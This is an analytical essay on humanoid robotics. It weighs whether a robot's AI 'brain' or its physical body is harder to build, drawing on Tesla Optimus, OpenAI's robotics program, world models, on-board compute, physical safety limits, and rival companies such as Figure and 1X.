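In October 2025, Musk said that the forearm and hand were "more difficult than the entire rest of the robot", according to Teslarati's *Tesla is stumped on how to engineer this Optimus part* (2025). The forearm matters because it contains most of the hand's actuators, much as a person's forearm contains most of the muscles that move the fingers. But Musk was comparing the forearm and hand only with the robot's other electromechanical parts, not with its brain.

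By July 2026, Musk was emphasizing manufacturing. In the transcript of Tesla's second-quarter earnings call (2026), he calls Optimus the hardest product Tesla has ever had to scale up, because every part is new. A carmaker can buy wheels and windshields from existing suppliers, but Tesla had to create a supply chain for Optimus or make the parts itself. According to The Next Web's *Musk says Optimus will be the hardest product Tesla has ever scaled*, Chinese competitors have an advantage here because they can get actuators and precision motors from the smartphone supply chain.

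Optimus has about 10,000 unique parts. If a single faulty part spoils a robot, Tesla needs fewer than one fault in about 95,000 parts for 90% of its robots to come out right the first time. One late part can also stop the whole line. *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Musk said in October that production would move only as fast as the slowest of the 10,000 things that have to go right.

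On the same call, Musk said Tesla still had to solve the AI, the electromechanical design, and reliability, which includes making sure a robot doesn't wear out after a month. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that an Optimus engineer named the hand and its custom gears as particular difficulties. Fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but survive constant rubbing, and unlike skin, they don't heal. The rest of the electromechanical design has largely settled, according to 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*.

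Tesla has missed its Optimus targets by a wide margin:

| Target | When Musk gave it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One or two thousand robots working in Tesla's factories in 2025 | 2024 | None doing useful work by January 2026 |
| About 10,000 robots built in 2025 | January 2025 | No evidence of even hundreds |
| 50,000 to 100,000 robots in 2026 | January 2025 | Several hundred a week by August 2026 |
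| 20,000 robots a week | Still the goal in October 2026 | At least a year away |

Some reports, such as Fortune's (2025) summary of the January call, give the 2025 target as several thousand robots, but Tesla missed that too. In January 2026, Electrek found no evidence that Tesla had built even hundreds, but The Next Web says that more than a thousand third-generation robots were collecting data in Tesla's factories that month. Electrek's account is more plausible because Tesla had not yet unveiled that generation.

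Tangermann takes the weekly figure for 2026 from The Information. At 300 robots a week from August to the end of December, Tesla would build about 6,600, far below the 50,000 it had projected for the year. 易 notes that Tesla's third-quarter report gives no output figure and leaves Optimus's capacity blank. *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026) adds that the report describes the robots from the new line in Fremont, California, as the first of production quality. Musk expects to deliver robots to other companies around the end of 2027. *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* (Hale, 2026) reports that he repeated the late-2027 date in December without saying how many robots Tesla would make.

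The missed targets are evidence of trouble with the body, but the brain contributed to them too. Tangermann reports that most of the robots are for testing and data collection, that they do only simple, repetitive work, and that they can take days to learn a basic task despite hundreds of thousands of hours of training data. A company whose robots could already do useful work would have a stronger reason to build them quickly, even if their hands needed frequent replacement.

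Tesla also needs bodies to improve the brain. Musk wants 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practice tasks in what he calls an Optimus Academy, because Tesla has no robot fleet that collects data the way its cars do. Building that many at 300 a week would take 8 to 15 months, so slow production of hands would also delay the brain's development.

### What remote control can prove

The teleoperation test provides the best argument for Altman, which has two premises and a conclusion:

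1. A person who drives the robot remotely can do the task.
2. The robot's own software can't do it with the same body.
3. The body is therefore good enough for the task, and what is missing is control.

The BEHAVIOR Challenge provides many such cases. People completed all 100 tasks with the simulated robot, while the best software succeeded in just under half of its attempts. Optimus may be a real-world case. In public demonstrations, the robots did simple things such as handing out bottles of water, and Electrek says they relied heavily on teleoperation. The bodies could evidently do these tasks, though Tesla may have used operators partly as a precaution around crowds.

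The first premise is true of fewer tasks than it may seem. Operators usually can't feel what the robot is touching and often have little control over individual fingers, so companies tend to record tasks that need neither. Holson points out that folding a towel takes little force at the wrist, requires only a simple pinch, and tolerates a centimeter of error. Success at folding towels is therefore weak evidence that the same hand could light a match.

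An operator's failure doesn't show that the body can't do the task. A beginner sometimes failed to move objects between two tables with the G1 robot, but an expert using the same robot always succeeded. Operators can also fail because they lack touch feedback.

The second premise also holds less and less often in narrow tasks. The G1's own policy did nearly as well as the expert, and π0.7 matched experienced operators at folding shirts. In these tasks, the robot's brain now performs nearly as well as people using the same controls. Further progress may require better hands or sensors, or practice beyond what operators can demonstrate.

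Even if both premises are true, the conclusion can be too strong. An operator who stands beside the robot and watches by eye has a better view than the robot's cameras provide. Success then shows that the motors and gripper are good enough, but it doesn't show that the sensors are, and they are also part of the body. A fair test would give the operator only the information the policy receives.

Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that could help with the opposite problem. The person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 centimeters from their own and feels some of the forces on its joints. If people could do a task with this feedback but not without it, the robot hand's mechanics would be good enough, and the missing part would be a sense of force.

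Remote control also can't show how much a body costs or how long it lasts. A hand that completes a task once may break after a month, and one that costs $20,000 may never pay for itself. Musk and McKinsey emphasize these problems, which the argument doesn't address.

### Cheap and agile bodies

The Chinese company Unitree has already made part of the body cheap. It launched the G1 in 2024 at $16,000, well below McKinsey's low-end figure of $30,000 for parts alone. The G1 is also agile, as the tests of NVIDIA's balance policy showed. Many laboratories now run their software on the G1, so a company can work on walking or whole-body movement without designing a robot first.

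This is strong evidence that some parts of a humanoid body are easier to build than Tesla's experience suggests. Still, the G1 is only about 1.3 meters tall, and the basic model comes without dexterous hands. Unitree's price is low partly because it leaves out the parts that Tesla finds hardest. The G1 shows that a company can make agile legs cheaply, but not that it can make a strong, full-size robot that has sensitive fingers and works two shifts a day.

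### Which reading survives

The order reading of Altman's claim, that a company works out the brain first and then the body, is the weakest. Tesla wants thousands of bodies to train the brain, and nobody can collect touch data from a robot that has no touch sensors. Gears and screws also take a long time to source, so a company that waited for a finished brain before starting on the body would lose years.

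Altman's claim that the brain is harder than the body is true of some tasks. If people can already do a job by controlling a robot remotely, using its own cameras and hands, the brain is the harder part that remains. There is no good evidence that this is true of fine work with the fingers, where the sensors, the touch recordings and the software that would use them are all missing or immature, and each depends on the others.

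The best-supported reading of Altman's claim is that the brain matters more than the body, especially if "body" means the robot's shape and design details, as it did in his own comparison. Better software has repeatedly turned failures into successes on what was probably the same hardware, as with Google's robot and the toolbox lid. Even Brooks agrees about shape, since he expects the successful "humanoids" of the next 15 years to have wheels, and many of them to have two-fingered grippers. It is less certain that the brain matters more than the hand, because most published comparisons change the software and keep the same hand.

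## What the claim implies for OpenAI's models

If the brain matters more than the robot's shape, OpenAI has to decide which of its models should become the brain. At the start of 2026, Shao reports, the company's researchers expected to build on the video generator Sora, because a model that makes realistic video must have learned something about how objects move. By November, OpenAI thought general models such as GPT-6 Astra were the better starting point.

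### A program for both brain and body

The Decoder dates the current robotics program to January 2025, and Shao dates it to 2024. Both may be right. In an early posting, *Research Engineer, Robotics*, OpenAI sought someone to train models for "our partners' robots", which fits 2024, when Figure was a partner. Later postings are about OpenAI's own machines. 虎嗅's *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (2026) says the team was only 166 days old when OpenAI dissolved it, counting from Altman's public call for staff at the end of May.

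*OpenAI Offers Robotics Engineers Base Salaries Up to $500K* (Cross, 2026) reports that Aditya Ramesh, who worked on the image generator DALL-E and on Sora, headed the program in September. The program grew out of his world-simulation research, which helps explain why OpenAI looked to video first.

OpenAI's immediate aim is modest. Its *Firmware Engineer, Robotics* describes robots that help skilled workers build infrastructure, and says that progress rests on "co-design between robotics hardware and ML research", meaning that engineers develop the machine and its learning methods together. This makes sense because hardware choices, such as the gear ratio, affect how well a robot's balance policy learns. Low gear ratios make the robot's legs easier to simulate.

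OpenAI listed 27 robotics jobs in September, up from 11 in May, according to Tătaru (2026), in *Salariu de 500.000 dolari pe an pentru un inginer*, who cites Business Insider. The number was still 27 in October. At another point, when OpenAI's careers page showed 23, the jobs divided roughly like this:

| Kind of work | Jobs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and firmware | 10 | Gears, motor magnets, heat, sensing |
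| Models, simulation and software | 6 | Training systems, faster model serving |
| Data collection | 3 | Running the recording stations |
| Parts supply and inventory | 2 | Buying components |
| Safety and legal | 2 | Lead safety engineer, commercial lawyer |

The list of robotics jobs understates the work on the brain, because OpenAI's language-model researchers contribute to it without holding robotics jobs. But it leaves little doubt that the company is developing control, actuators and manufacturing together. OpenAI's *Control Systems Software Engineer, Robotics* makes one engineer responsible for everything from single actuators to the policy for the whole robot, as well as working on reinforcement learning and advising on the mechanical and electrical design.

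OpenAI's job posting *Technical Program Manager, Actuators* covers work from first goals to production, including manufacturing and suppliers. OpenAI has other postings for engineers to design the motors' fixed and spinning parts and to build stands for testing actuators. In January, it invited US manufacturers to propose motors, gearboxes and power electronics for its hardware. It plans to choose suppliers in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026).

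Guy Hoffman, an engineering professor at Cornell, read all 27 listings for Business Insider and concluded that OpenAI was assembling a team to design custom robots. According to 钛媒体's *OpenAI 曾说只做大脑，如今招了 27 个制造身体的员工*, mentions of batteries and laser rangefinders suggested to him a robot that moves around without a cable, though he couldn't tell whether it has wheels or legs. He also saw few electronics jobs, so he thought OpenAI would probably buy its cameras, microphones and laser scanners.

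OpenAI's job listings fit Altman's actual words better than the press paraphrase, since a company that thought the body unimportant could buy a few hundred Unitree G1s and hire only programmers. OpenAI can settle the robot's final shape later, but it has to choose the actuators early because policies are trained to move a particular set of them. The 钛媒体 columnist goes further and argues that OpenAI's robots are mainly for collecting data, since the listings contain no production targets. That is speculation, but it would explain why OpenAI spends money on hardware while emphasizing the brain.

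Salaries weakly support the same conclusion. Cross reports that the best-paid job, at up to $500,000, is for an engineer who builds data systems for training. The control engineer can earn $460,000 and the actuator manager $285,000. These figures also reflect how hard other companies compete for each kind of engineer.

The November reorganization may make co-design harder, because the researchers now report to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, while the hardware staff report to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. David Schnurr, an OpenAI engineer, responded that the robotics work was continuing and that 15 jobs were open, according to 智东西. That is down from 27, but OpenAI may have filled some of the positions. It has not announced whether the data laboratory or the prototypes will change.

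### Choosing an action by predicting its result

The Sora plan depended on the idea of a world model. Unlike a policy, a world model takes in a proposed action and predicts what the robot will sense afterwards:

next observation ≈ f(o, a)

Here f is the world model, o the current observation and a the action. To choose a movement, a planning program runs several candidate actions through the model, where dropping a mug does no damage, and scores each prediction by its distance from the goal. The robot carries out the action with the lowest score and takes new images, and the program starts again.

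Suppose the robot has to move a mug of coffee onto a tray 20 centimeters away. It can push the mug or lift it by the handle. Let the score be the final distance from the target in centimeters, or 100 if the coffee spills. The model predicts that a push will leave the mug 1 centimeter off, with a 30% chance of tipping it over. Lifting will leave it 3 centimeters off, with a 5% chance of dropping it. The expected scores are

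push: 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 100 = 30.7

lift: 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 100 = 7.85

so the robot lifts the mug.

Suppose the model has learned the wrong friction and predicts only a 2% chance of tipping. The score for pushing falls to 2.98, and the robot pushes, although the real risk is still 30%. The search makes such errors worse because it selects the action with the lowest predicted score, which tends to favor actions whose risks the model underestimates. A longer list of candidates is more likely to include such an action.

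A robot can also get its movements from video without comparing candidates. A video model generates a short clip of the robot doing the task successfully. A second network, an *inverse dynamics model*, works out which commands would produce the change from each frame to the next. If the elbow is at 0.30 radians in one frame and 0.34 in the next, the network outputs a target near 0.34. It doesn't need to recognize mugs or trays, so engineers can train it on recordings of the robot moving aimlessly.

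### What robots have done with world models

Meta tested the first method in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). The model learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It predicts vectors that summarize the next image instead of generating the image itself, and a planner compares them with the vectors for a photograph of the goal.

Meta ran it on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. The arms picked up and placed a cup in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%. Researchers had to supply photographs of the intermediate stages as well as the goal. Planning took 16 seconds per action, so a task with 20 actions would need more than five minutes of computing. A model that generated full images took about 4 minutes per action.

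The robot maker 1X uses the second method in its household humanoid, Neo. Its model, announced in January 2026, generates video of Neo doing the task and extracts the movements from it. 1X found that a clip could look right while Neo's real hand stopped short of the object or overshot it. Much of the training video came from a single camera and contained little information about depth.

NVIDIA's GR00T 2, released in November 2026, uses recent video, an instruction and the robot's state to turn noise into the next few predicted video frames and a short sequence of movements, generating both together. 凤凰网 reports an average success rate of 40% on 50 tasks for which the model had no training on the test robot. With five demonstrations of each task, the rate rose to 95%. The demonstrations took less than 3 minutes per task, and the extra training took about half an hour on one consumer graphics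 card.

GR00T 2 is the best evidence that OpenAI's original plan could have worked. It doesn't show how much the predicted video contributes, because the model also learned from robot movements, and ifeng.com (凤凰网) gives no result for a version without video.

The main doubt about the approach is whether the predicted physics is right. OpenAI's own report on the first Sora, *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), said that the model got many basic interactions wrong, such as glass shattering. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) tested Sora and several rivals by having them continue films of real experiments. It found that their understanding of physics was very limited and unrelated to how realistic the video looked. Newer models are probably better, but the lack of a relationship suggests that realistic video is weak evidence that a world model's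 physics is accurate.

Manipulation is hard for video models because success often depends on tiny details. In an image from a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels, a 5-millimeter gap between a finger and a mug handle one meter away is 3 pixels wide. If the model closed the gap by mistake, a viewer would hardly notice, but the robot would miss the handle. An object's weight also isn't visible until something moves.

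Errors also accumulate when a model predicts several steps ahead, since each prediction becomes the input for the next. Planning only a second or so ahead and then taking new images limits the buildup, but the robot has to wait for the computer more often.

OpenAI could still use world models for practice and testing. OpenAI's *Physics Simulation Engineer, Robotics* proposes using them to narrow the sim-to-real gap, and its *Simulation Realism Engineer* seeks someone to tune contact and friction in ordinary simulators until they match measurements. A policy does less damage when it fails in a predicted kitchen than in a real one. Wrong predictions are also less dangerous at this stage, because engineers can check the policy on a robot before anyone relies on it.

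### Three possible designs

OpenAI has not disclosed how its robot's brain will work, so the following comparison is analysis. Its research leaves three plausible designs:

| Design | What OpenAI can reuse | What needs new data | What must run on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A GPT model plans and calls a separate movement model | The GPT model, almost unchanged | The movement model | The movement model and balance |
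| One GPT model that also trains on actions | GPT's knowledge and training systems | The link from images and words to movements | A small version of the model, or a fast network attached to it, and balance |
| A video model with an action output | Sora research and ordinary video | The link from video to commands | The action output and balance, plus video prediction if every movement depends on it |

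*A separate movement model* would be the quickest to build, and Google already works this way. OpenAI could keep improving GPT for all its customers and train a different movement model for each robot. 虎嗅's *OpenAI 重新造机器人* (2026) inferred from the September job listings that OpenAI was heading toward this layered design, possibly with the layers trained together.

This design also allows for other companies' data. The MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake has pointed out that robot companies working in factories collect data about each site that general datasets can't reproduce (O’Shei, 2026, *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*). A factory could train the movement model on its own parts and use OpenAI's model as the planner.

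The weak point is the connection between the two models. When Astra only named steps for the action model π0.5 in the RoboDojo tests, the pair did no better than π0.5 alone. Words carry limited information. "Lift the mug carefully," for example, leaves out where the handle is and how far the coffee is from the rim. Letting the planner check each movement helped a lot, but the robot then has to wait for the planner.

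*One model for everything* is closest to what OpenAI says it now wants. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, told Shao that OpenAI probably sees robotics as "no longer a special problem". On this view, robot control is one more use of a general model, as coding and legal work already are.

Astranomy, an October study by NVIDIA, supports the idea. Astra controlled simulated robots directly and succeeded in 66.3% of attempts on a test called RoboLab-120, compared with 51.0% for the best specialized robot model. Astra reached 74.8% when NVIDIA's researchers also gave it a running record of its actions and had it check the results.

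Astra might do even better after training on robot actions, but NVIDIA's study didn't test that. The ScaleVLA experiments suggest that a very large model would need few demonstrations per task. After that training, the same weights would hold knowledge about forks and about how to move a gripper, so the model wouldn't have to put what it knows into verbal instructions before the robot could act on it.

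But OpenAI would not be the only company able to use this method. In tests that Anthropic ran itself in November, its Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 64.9% of attempts on RoboDojo's simulated tasks. The previous version, Fable 5.1, had scored 27.6%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8% in the same setup. A single update to a general model more than doubled its score, which supports this design but weakens OpenAI's lead.

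The design is also expensive. In the NVIDIA study's better arrangement, each success used about 30.9 million tokens and cost an estimated $36.40, more than Figure pays a person for an hour of recording training data. But prices for a given level of ability have fallen quickly, so cost alone is a poor reason to reject the design.

Robots may still need separate practice at tasks that require precise contact. Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, says GPT-6 exceeded his expectations on the company's robots, but he also says the best general models often fail in the last few millimeters when fitting parts together. NVIDIA used reinforcement learning on real robots for such tasks and reached success rates of 94% for inserting a cable and 96% for plugging in a charger.

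OpenAI's plan in early 2026 was a video model with an action output. The plan is attractive because most of the training needs no robot. Sora's researchers already know how to train on enormous amounts of video, and the GR00T 2 results suggest that a few minutes of demonstrations can then be enough for a new task. OpenAI had also prepared for this in its hiring. A 2025 job posting listed world modeling among the abilities it wanted from its robot models, and another was for an engineer to reconstruct scenes in 3D from several cameras.

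According to 虎嗅, OpenAI has now skipped a step that involved *distilling* an internal video model, which normally means training a smaller, faster model to imitate a large one. This is only moderate evidence that video is the worse route, because money may have influenced the decision as much as results did. OpenAI had already shut down Sora to free computers for other work, and it is trying to reduce its losses before a possible stock-market listing.

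A mixture of the first two designs looks most likely. Physical Intelligence already attaches a small action network to a vision-language model, and OpenAI could attach one to a GPT model.

### What has to run on the robot

Delay rules out some arrangements whatever the model can do. If something moves at speed v and the robot needs a time t to respond, the robot's information is out of date by a distance

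d = v × t

Suppose a bracket passes on a conveyor belt at 20 centimeters a second:

| Controller | Time to respond | How far the bracket moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, one inference in NVIDIA's test | 18.56 seconds | 3.7 meters |
| π0.7 at the longest delay in its training | 0.24 seconds | 4.8 centimeters |
| A balance policy running 50 times a second | 0.02 seconds | 4 millimeters |

A robot can compensate for a steady delay by predicting where the bracket will be, but it can't predict when a person will step in front of the belt. The simulator in the NVIDIA test paused until Astra responded, whereas a factory would keep running during the delay.

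Faster chips in a data center would shorten the 18 seconds, but the robot would still depend on its connection. O'Shei argues that the cloud may be the right place for planning, while control and safety functions have to work with or without a network. A half-second dropout matters little while a robot is deciding which shelf to visit next, but during a step it is long enough for a small lean to more than triple.

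Running a whole GPT model on the robot isn't practical with today's hardware. To generate one token, a computer has to read all the weights the model uses for that token out of memory. The minimum time per token is

time = size of those weights / memory speed

NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a computer made for humanoids, has 128 gigabytes of memory and can read 273 gigabytes of it a second. At one byte per parameter, a model of π0.7's size, with 5 billion parameters, needs at least 18 milliseconds per pass. The largest model in the ScaleVLA study, with 552 billion parameters, is more than four times the size of the memory. Even if it fitted, reading all of it would take 2 seconds per token. Many large models use only part of their weights for each token, which reduces the time but not the memory they need.

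Engineers can shrink a model by storing its parameters less precisely or by distilling it. They can also have the on-board network generate movements with flow matching, as π0 does, rather than as tokens. OpenAI's *Inference Engineer, Robotics* job posting describes related work, which includes making models run faster and helping researchers design models that are easy to run.

凤凰网 found that OpenAI was still advertising for on-board computing in mid-November, after the reorganization, so the company evidently doesn't expect to run everything from its data centers. The listing doesn't show which of the three designs OpenAI will choose, because all three need a fast layer on the robot.

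### Safety when the output is force

Chatbot makers train their models to refuse harmful requests. That training is useful in a robot too, but most accidents don't begin with a harmful request. A robot asked to bring someone coffee can still hit a child on the way. The danger comes from the robot's movement and surroundings, which may not be evident from the request.

A robot also can't take back a movement. A person can read a bad answer from a chatbot and ignore it, but a robot's output takes effect before anyone has reviewed it. Stopping isn't always safe. A robot that freezes while holding a pan over a flame, or halfway through handing someone a heavy box, may do more harm than one that finishes the task.

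Google DeepMind tests the judgment part with ASIMOV, a benchmark it introduced in 2025. Its questions, drawn partly from hospital reports of real injuries, ask whether an action is acceptable in a given situation. Google also tried giving models a "constitution", a written list of rules for robots. With the best rules, which a model had generated from such situations, the answers agreed with people's judgments 84.3% of the time, more often than with no rules or with rules written by people. A later version added questions about videos.

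An 84.3% score leaves a lot of disagreement, although the questions were meant to be difficult. The bigger limitation is that ASIMOV tests only a model's answers about actions. The Claude tests with the toddler showed that good answers don't guarantee good behavior in a robot, since a model can answer correctly that knives are dangerous to toddlers and still fail to detect the toddler.

Robot makers therefore also set limits outside the model. The simplest is a cap on speed. If the contact between a robot's arm and a person's hand behaves like a spring, all the arm's energy of motion goes into compressing it, and the peak force is

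F = v × √(m × k)

where m is the moving mass and k the stiffness of the contact. With 2 kilograms and 50,000 newtons per meter, an arm moving at 1 meter a second hits with about 316 newtons. At 0.25 meters a second, the force is 79 newtons.

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, allows up to 280 newtons for a brief impact on the hand and 140 newtons for a sustained squeeze. In this example, the arm would have to stay below about 0.89 meters a second. More sensitive parts of the body, such as the face, have lower limits. A program separate from the policy can enforce the speed limit even when the policy makes a mistake.

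Capping force is harder than capping speed, because a joint's torque supports and moves the arm as well as pressing on whatever the hand touches. The shoulder in the earlier example needs about 14 newton-meters just to hold up an arm and a full mug. If the controller caps the torque at 20 newton-meters, the shoulder has 6 left for pushing upward, which gives 10 newtons at a hand 0.6 meters away. When the arm pushes downward, its weight and the mug's add to the force, so the hand can press with 57 newtons under the same cap. The safety program therefore needs data on the arm's position and load, and ideally a direct measurement of contact force.

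Limits also make the robot less useful. A slow arm sorts fewer brackets, and a robot that can only push gently can't open a heavy door. A common compromise lets the robot move quickly when nobody is near and slows it as a person approaches, but this protects people only if the sensors detect them.

The firmware posting describes another layer of protection: fault detection, watchdogs and safe states. A *watchdog* is a timer that the control program has to keep resetting. If the program crashes or the next command arrives late, the timer runs out and the firmware puts the robot into a state that should be safe. For an arm bolted to a table, that usually means applying the brakes. A humanoid would fall over, so its safe state may have to be a controlled crouch, which requires the balance policy to keep working and so makes a learned network part of the safety system.

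OpenAI is recruiting a *Lead Safety Engineer, Robotics* to plan for such situations. The posting asks for experience with ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, and with general standards for safety-critical controls. The engineer will analyze hazards and write safety cases, which are arguments, backed by evidence, that a machine is safe enough for a particular use. The posting suggests that OpenAI intends to do this work before it sells robots, but it contains no limits or test results.

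Frequent updates would make a safety case harder to maintain. OpenAI improves its general models every few months, and a new version may move a robot differently in situations that engineers have already tested. They would have to repeat those tests, along with benchmarks like ASIMOV, for every version. A speed limit in the firmware stays the same when the model changes, but it doesn't account for what the robot is holding, and a sharp knife can cut a child at any speed the limit allows.

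## How rival companies split brain and body

OpenAI plans to build both the brain and the body, as Tesla, Figure, 1X and XPENG do. Google DeepMind, Physical Intelligence, Skild AI and NVIDIA build brains for robots that other companies make, while Unitree grew by selling bodies that its customers program. These choices are indirect evidence about which part is harder, since companies tend to buy parts that are easy to get. But a company may also build a part to save money or collect data.

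| Company | What it builds | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Both | Several hundred robots a week (August 2026), with deliveries to other companies planned for late 2027 |
| Figure | Both | Robots sorting parts at a BMW plant (June 2026) |
| 1X | Both | Over 10,000 orders, none delivered to consumers (August 2026) |
| XPENG | Both | Aimed to start mass production by the end of 2026 (November 2025) |
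| Google DeepMind | Brain | Trial at two Mercedes-Benz plants (November 2026) |
| Physical Intelligence | Brain | Customers adapting its model to their own machines (October 2026) |
| Skild AI | Brain | About $30 million in revenue in 2025 |
| NVIDIA | Brain and onboard computers | Released its GR00T 2 model (November 2026) |
| Unitree | Mainly bodies | Over 5,500 humanoids shipped in 2025 |

### Companies that build both

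The main argument for building both the brain and the body is that they have to fit each other closely. Sacra's *Hardware-Coupled AI for Humanoids* explains that a humanoid has to turn camera images, speech, joint positions, battery limits and actuator behavior into movement within a split second. If a new gearbox makes a finger respond 30 milliseconds late, a company that makes the whole robot can add the delay to its simulator and retrain the policy, or change the gearbox. An outside software supplier first has to discover the delay, and it can't change the gearbox.

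Figure takes this argument further than most. It designs its own motors, sensors and batteries, and its founder and chief executive, Brett Adcock, says companies that rely on vendors may be unable to understand or repair faults. Yet Adcock doesn't consider the body the harder part. He said "This is an intelligence problem" and rejected the idea that humanoids are a manufacturing race in a 2026 interview, Sourcery's *Brett Adcock, CEO of Figure*.

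Adcock may be able to say this because Figure's hardware has improved so much. He says the company's first robot ran for about an hour before a fault and the second for about a day, while the whole fleet of the third model has faults weekly. He doesn't define a fault or give the size of the fleet, so the figures are only a rough guide. But a robot that stopped every hour would have needed help about eight times in a shift, however good its policy was.

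Figure's spending also fits Adcock's view. The company has raised nearly $2 billion and plans to train its models on up to 100,000 graphics processors with the computing company Nscale, according to 虎嗅.

Musk emphasizes manufacturing the body more, though he also considers the AI unsolved. Tesla had not shipped a robot to any customer by early September, according to Humanoid.guide.

1X, which started in Norway in 2014, has put a lot of work into the hand. 智东西's *孙正义，盯上了人形机器人公司1X* (2026) reports that the company introduced a tendon-driven hand for its household robot, Neo, in July. The hand has 25 degrees of freedom, and its fingertips measure pressure and where contact occurs, roughly the kind of sensing Brooks considers indispensable. Neo weighs about 30 kilograms and has a soft outer structure, which should make a fall or collision in a home less dangerous.

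1X began taking orders for Neo in October 2025 at about $20,000 each and received more than 10,000 in the first week. By 27 August 2026 it had not delivered one to a consumer. A reservation cost only $200, so the orders show interest more than sales. 1X said at the launch that its staff could remotely guide Neo through chores it had not learned, so even after deliveries begin, the number of robots in homes won't show how much they do without help.

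Less public evidence is available about XPENG's humanoid, Iron. XPENG showed a new version in November 2025, and the robot uses chips that the company also designed for its cars. Like Tesla, XPENG can draw on its experience with manufacturing and driving software, but that experience doesn't provide a dexterous hand.

### Figure's robots at BMW and in homes

Figure's work at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, shows why deployment claims need checking. In February 2025, Adcock said a "fleet" of Figure robots was already at work there. Fortune (2025) reported in April that BMW said a Figure robot had operated only outside production hours until sometime in March, practicing picking up and placing parts.

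The deployed robots did go on to do real work. Adcock told Sourcery that a small batch ran there every day for six months in 2025. Sacra's total of about 1,250 running hours works out to just under 10 hours per weekday over six months, so it seems only one robot was usually working at a time.

BMW took the newer Figure 03 in June 2026. *На заводе BMW трудоустроили человекоподобных роботов* (Сергеев, 2026) describes it sorting incoming components and placing them in the right order in carts, which automated vehicles then take to the assembly line. Google's model did a similar job at Mercedes-Benz, so both strategies have reached similar factory work, though only Google has published a success rate for it.

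Figure reported that its Helix 2.5 model completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). The chores included tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. At that rate, a robot would finish five chores in a row about 6% of the time if its failures were independent.

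Adcock's own standard is much higher. He wants a robot to do seven to ten hours of housework every day without failure or human intervention, and no company has demonstrated that.

### Why Figure left OpenAI

For a year, Figure got part of its robots' brain from OpenAI. On 29 February 2024, it announced a collaboration agreement with OpenAI and a $675 million funding round that valued Figure at $2.6 billion. The investors included Jeff Bezos, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI's startup fund. O'Brien reported that OpenAI would build specialized models for Figure's humanoids, probably based on GPT, DALL-E and Sora. Figure said the models would help its robots "process and reason from language".

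Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice president of product and partnerships, said of the deal that the company had "always planned to come back to robotics" and saw a way to do so with Figure, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA and Microsoft-backed humanoid robot maker signs with OpenAI*. Figure's second robot, Figure 02, used OpenAI's models for speech and vision.

In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI staff had discussed building their own humanoid robot. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI has considered developing a humanoid robot* (2024) relayed the report, which gave no timetable or intended use. OpenAI, Figure's partner, was now also a possible competitor.

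Adcock ended Figure's collaboration agreement with OpenAI six weeks later, on 4 February 2025. Announcing the decision on X, in a post that ForkLog reproduced, he said that Figure had made a major breakthrough in robot AI "built entirely in-house" and would show something new on a humanoid within 30 days. Figure announced Helix later that month.

Reports agree that Figure left, but they emphasize different reasons, and Adcock himself has given several:

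- *Integration.* In comments to TechCrunch, he said that a company has to develop robot AI together with the rest of the robot, and that Figure could no more outsource its AI than its hardware.
- *Commodity models.* Two days after the announcement, he wrote that language models were getting smarter but more commoditized and had become "the smallest piece of the puzzle". Designing models for high-rate robot control was much harder, he said, as quoted in The Decoder's *Robotics startup Figure AI drops OpenAI* (2025).
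- *Poor fit.* heise's *Intelligent humanoid robots* gives the reason as OpenAI's models being too general for Figure's robots.
- *Quality and competition.* In the 2026 interview, he said that Figure's team had been "running circles around OpenAI", and that OpenAI was becoming interested in robotics as it watched Figure. "And so I fired him", he added, presumably meaning Altman.

Shao gives a more neutral version, in which the partnership ended when Figure said it would develop its own robot AI.

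In 2025, Adcock talked about what a robot company needs. His 2026 account is compatible with that but adds a concern about keeping Figure's methods from a possible rival. A company could reasonably leave for that reason even if OpenAI's models had worked well.

The collaboration was also a poor test of whether a company can outsource robot control. Adcock said the two companies had worked on language models for robotics, and OpenAI's known contribution to Figure 02 was speech and vision. If someone else had to supply the fast motor commands, the companies' split is weak evidence about whether OpenAI could have supplied them.

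Figure built Helix's slow network on an open-weight vision-language model, which anyone can download. This supports Adcock's claim that general language ability had become a commodity, but it weakens the broader claim that a robot company can't use outside AI. Figure needed to own the trained system and be able to change it, which it could do with a downloaded model but not with a competitor's service.

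Later results make "the smallest piece" look too dismissive. Anthropic's update from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 more than doubled its success rate on RoboDojo, so the choice of general model can make a large difference. "Commodity" has proved more accurate, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell models that can direct a robot.

### OpenAI's other investments

OpenAI also invested in companies on both sides of the divide. Invezz's *OpenAI IPO push sparks plans for robotics, hardware spinoff* (2026) cites 1X as saying that OpenAI led 1X's Series A2 funding round. OpenAI invested in that $23.5 million round in March 2023 through its startup fund. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ‘considered’ building a humanoid robot* (December 2024) lists Figure, 1X, and Physical Intelligence as OpenAI investments.

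OpenAI held talks about buying the humanoid maker 1X, but they failed, 智东西 reported in August, citing The Information. Buying 1X would have given OpenAI a finished robot, a new hand and a list of customers. It would also have been a faster way to get robot bodies than hiring engineers to design actuators. 智东西 didn't explain why the talks failed.

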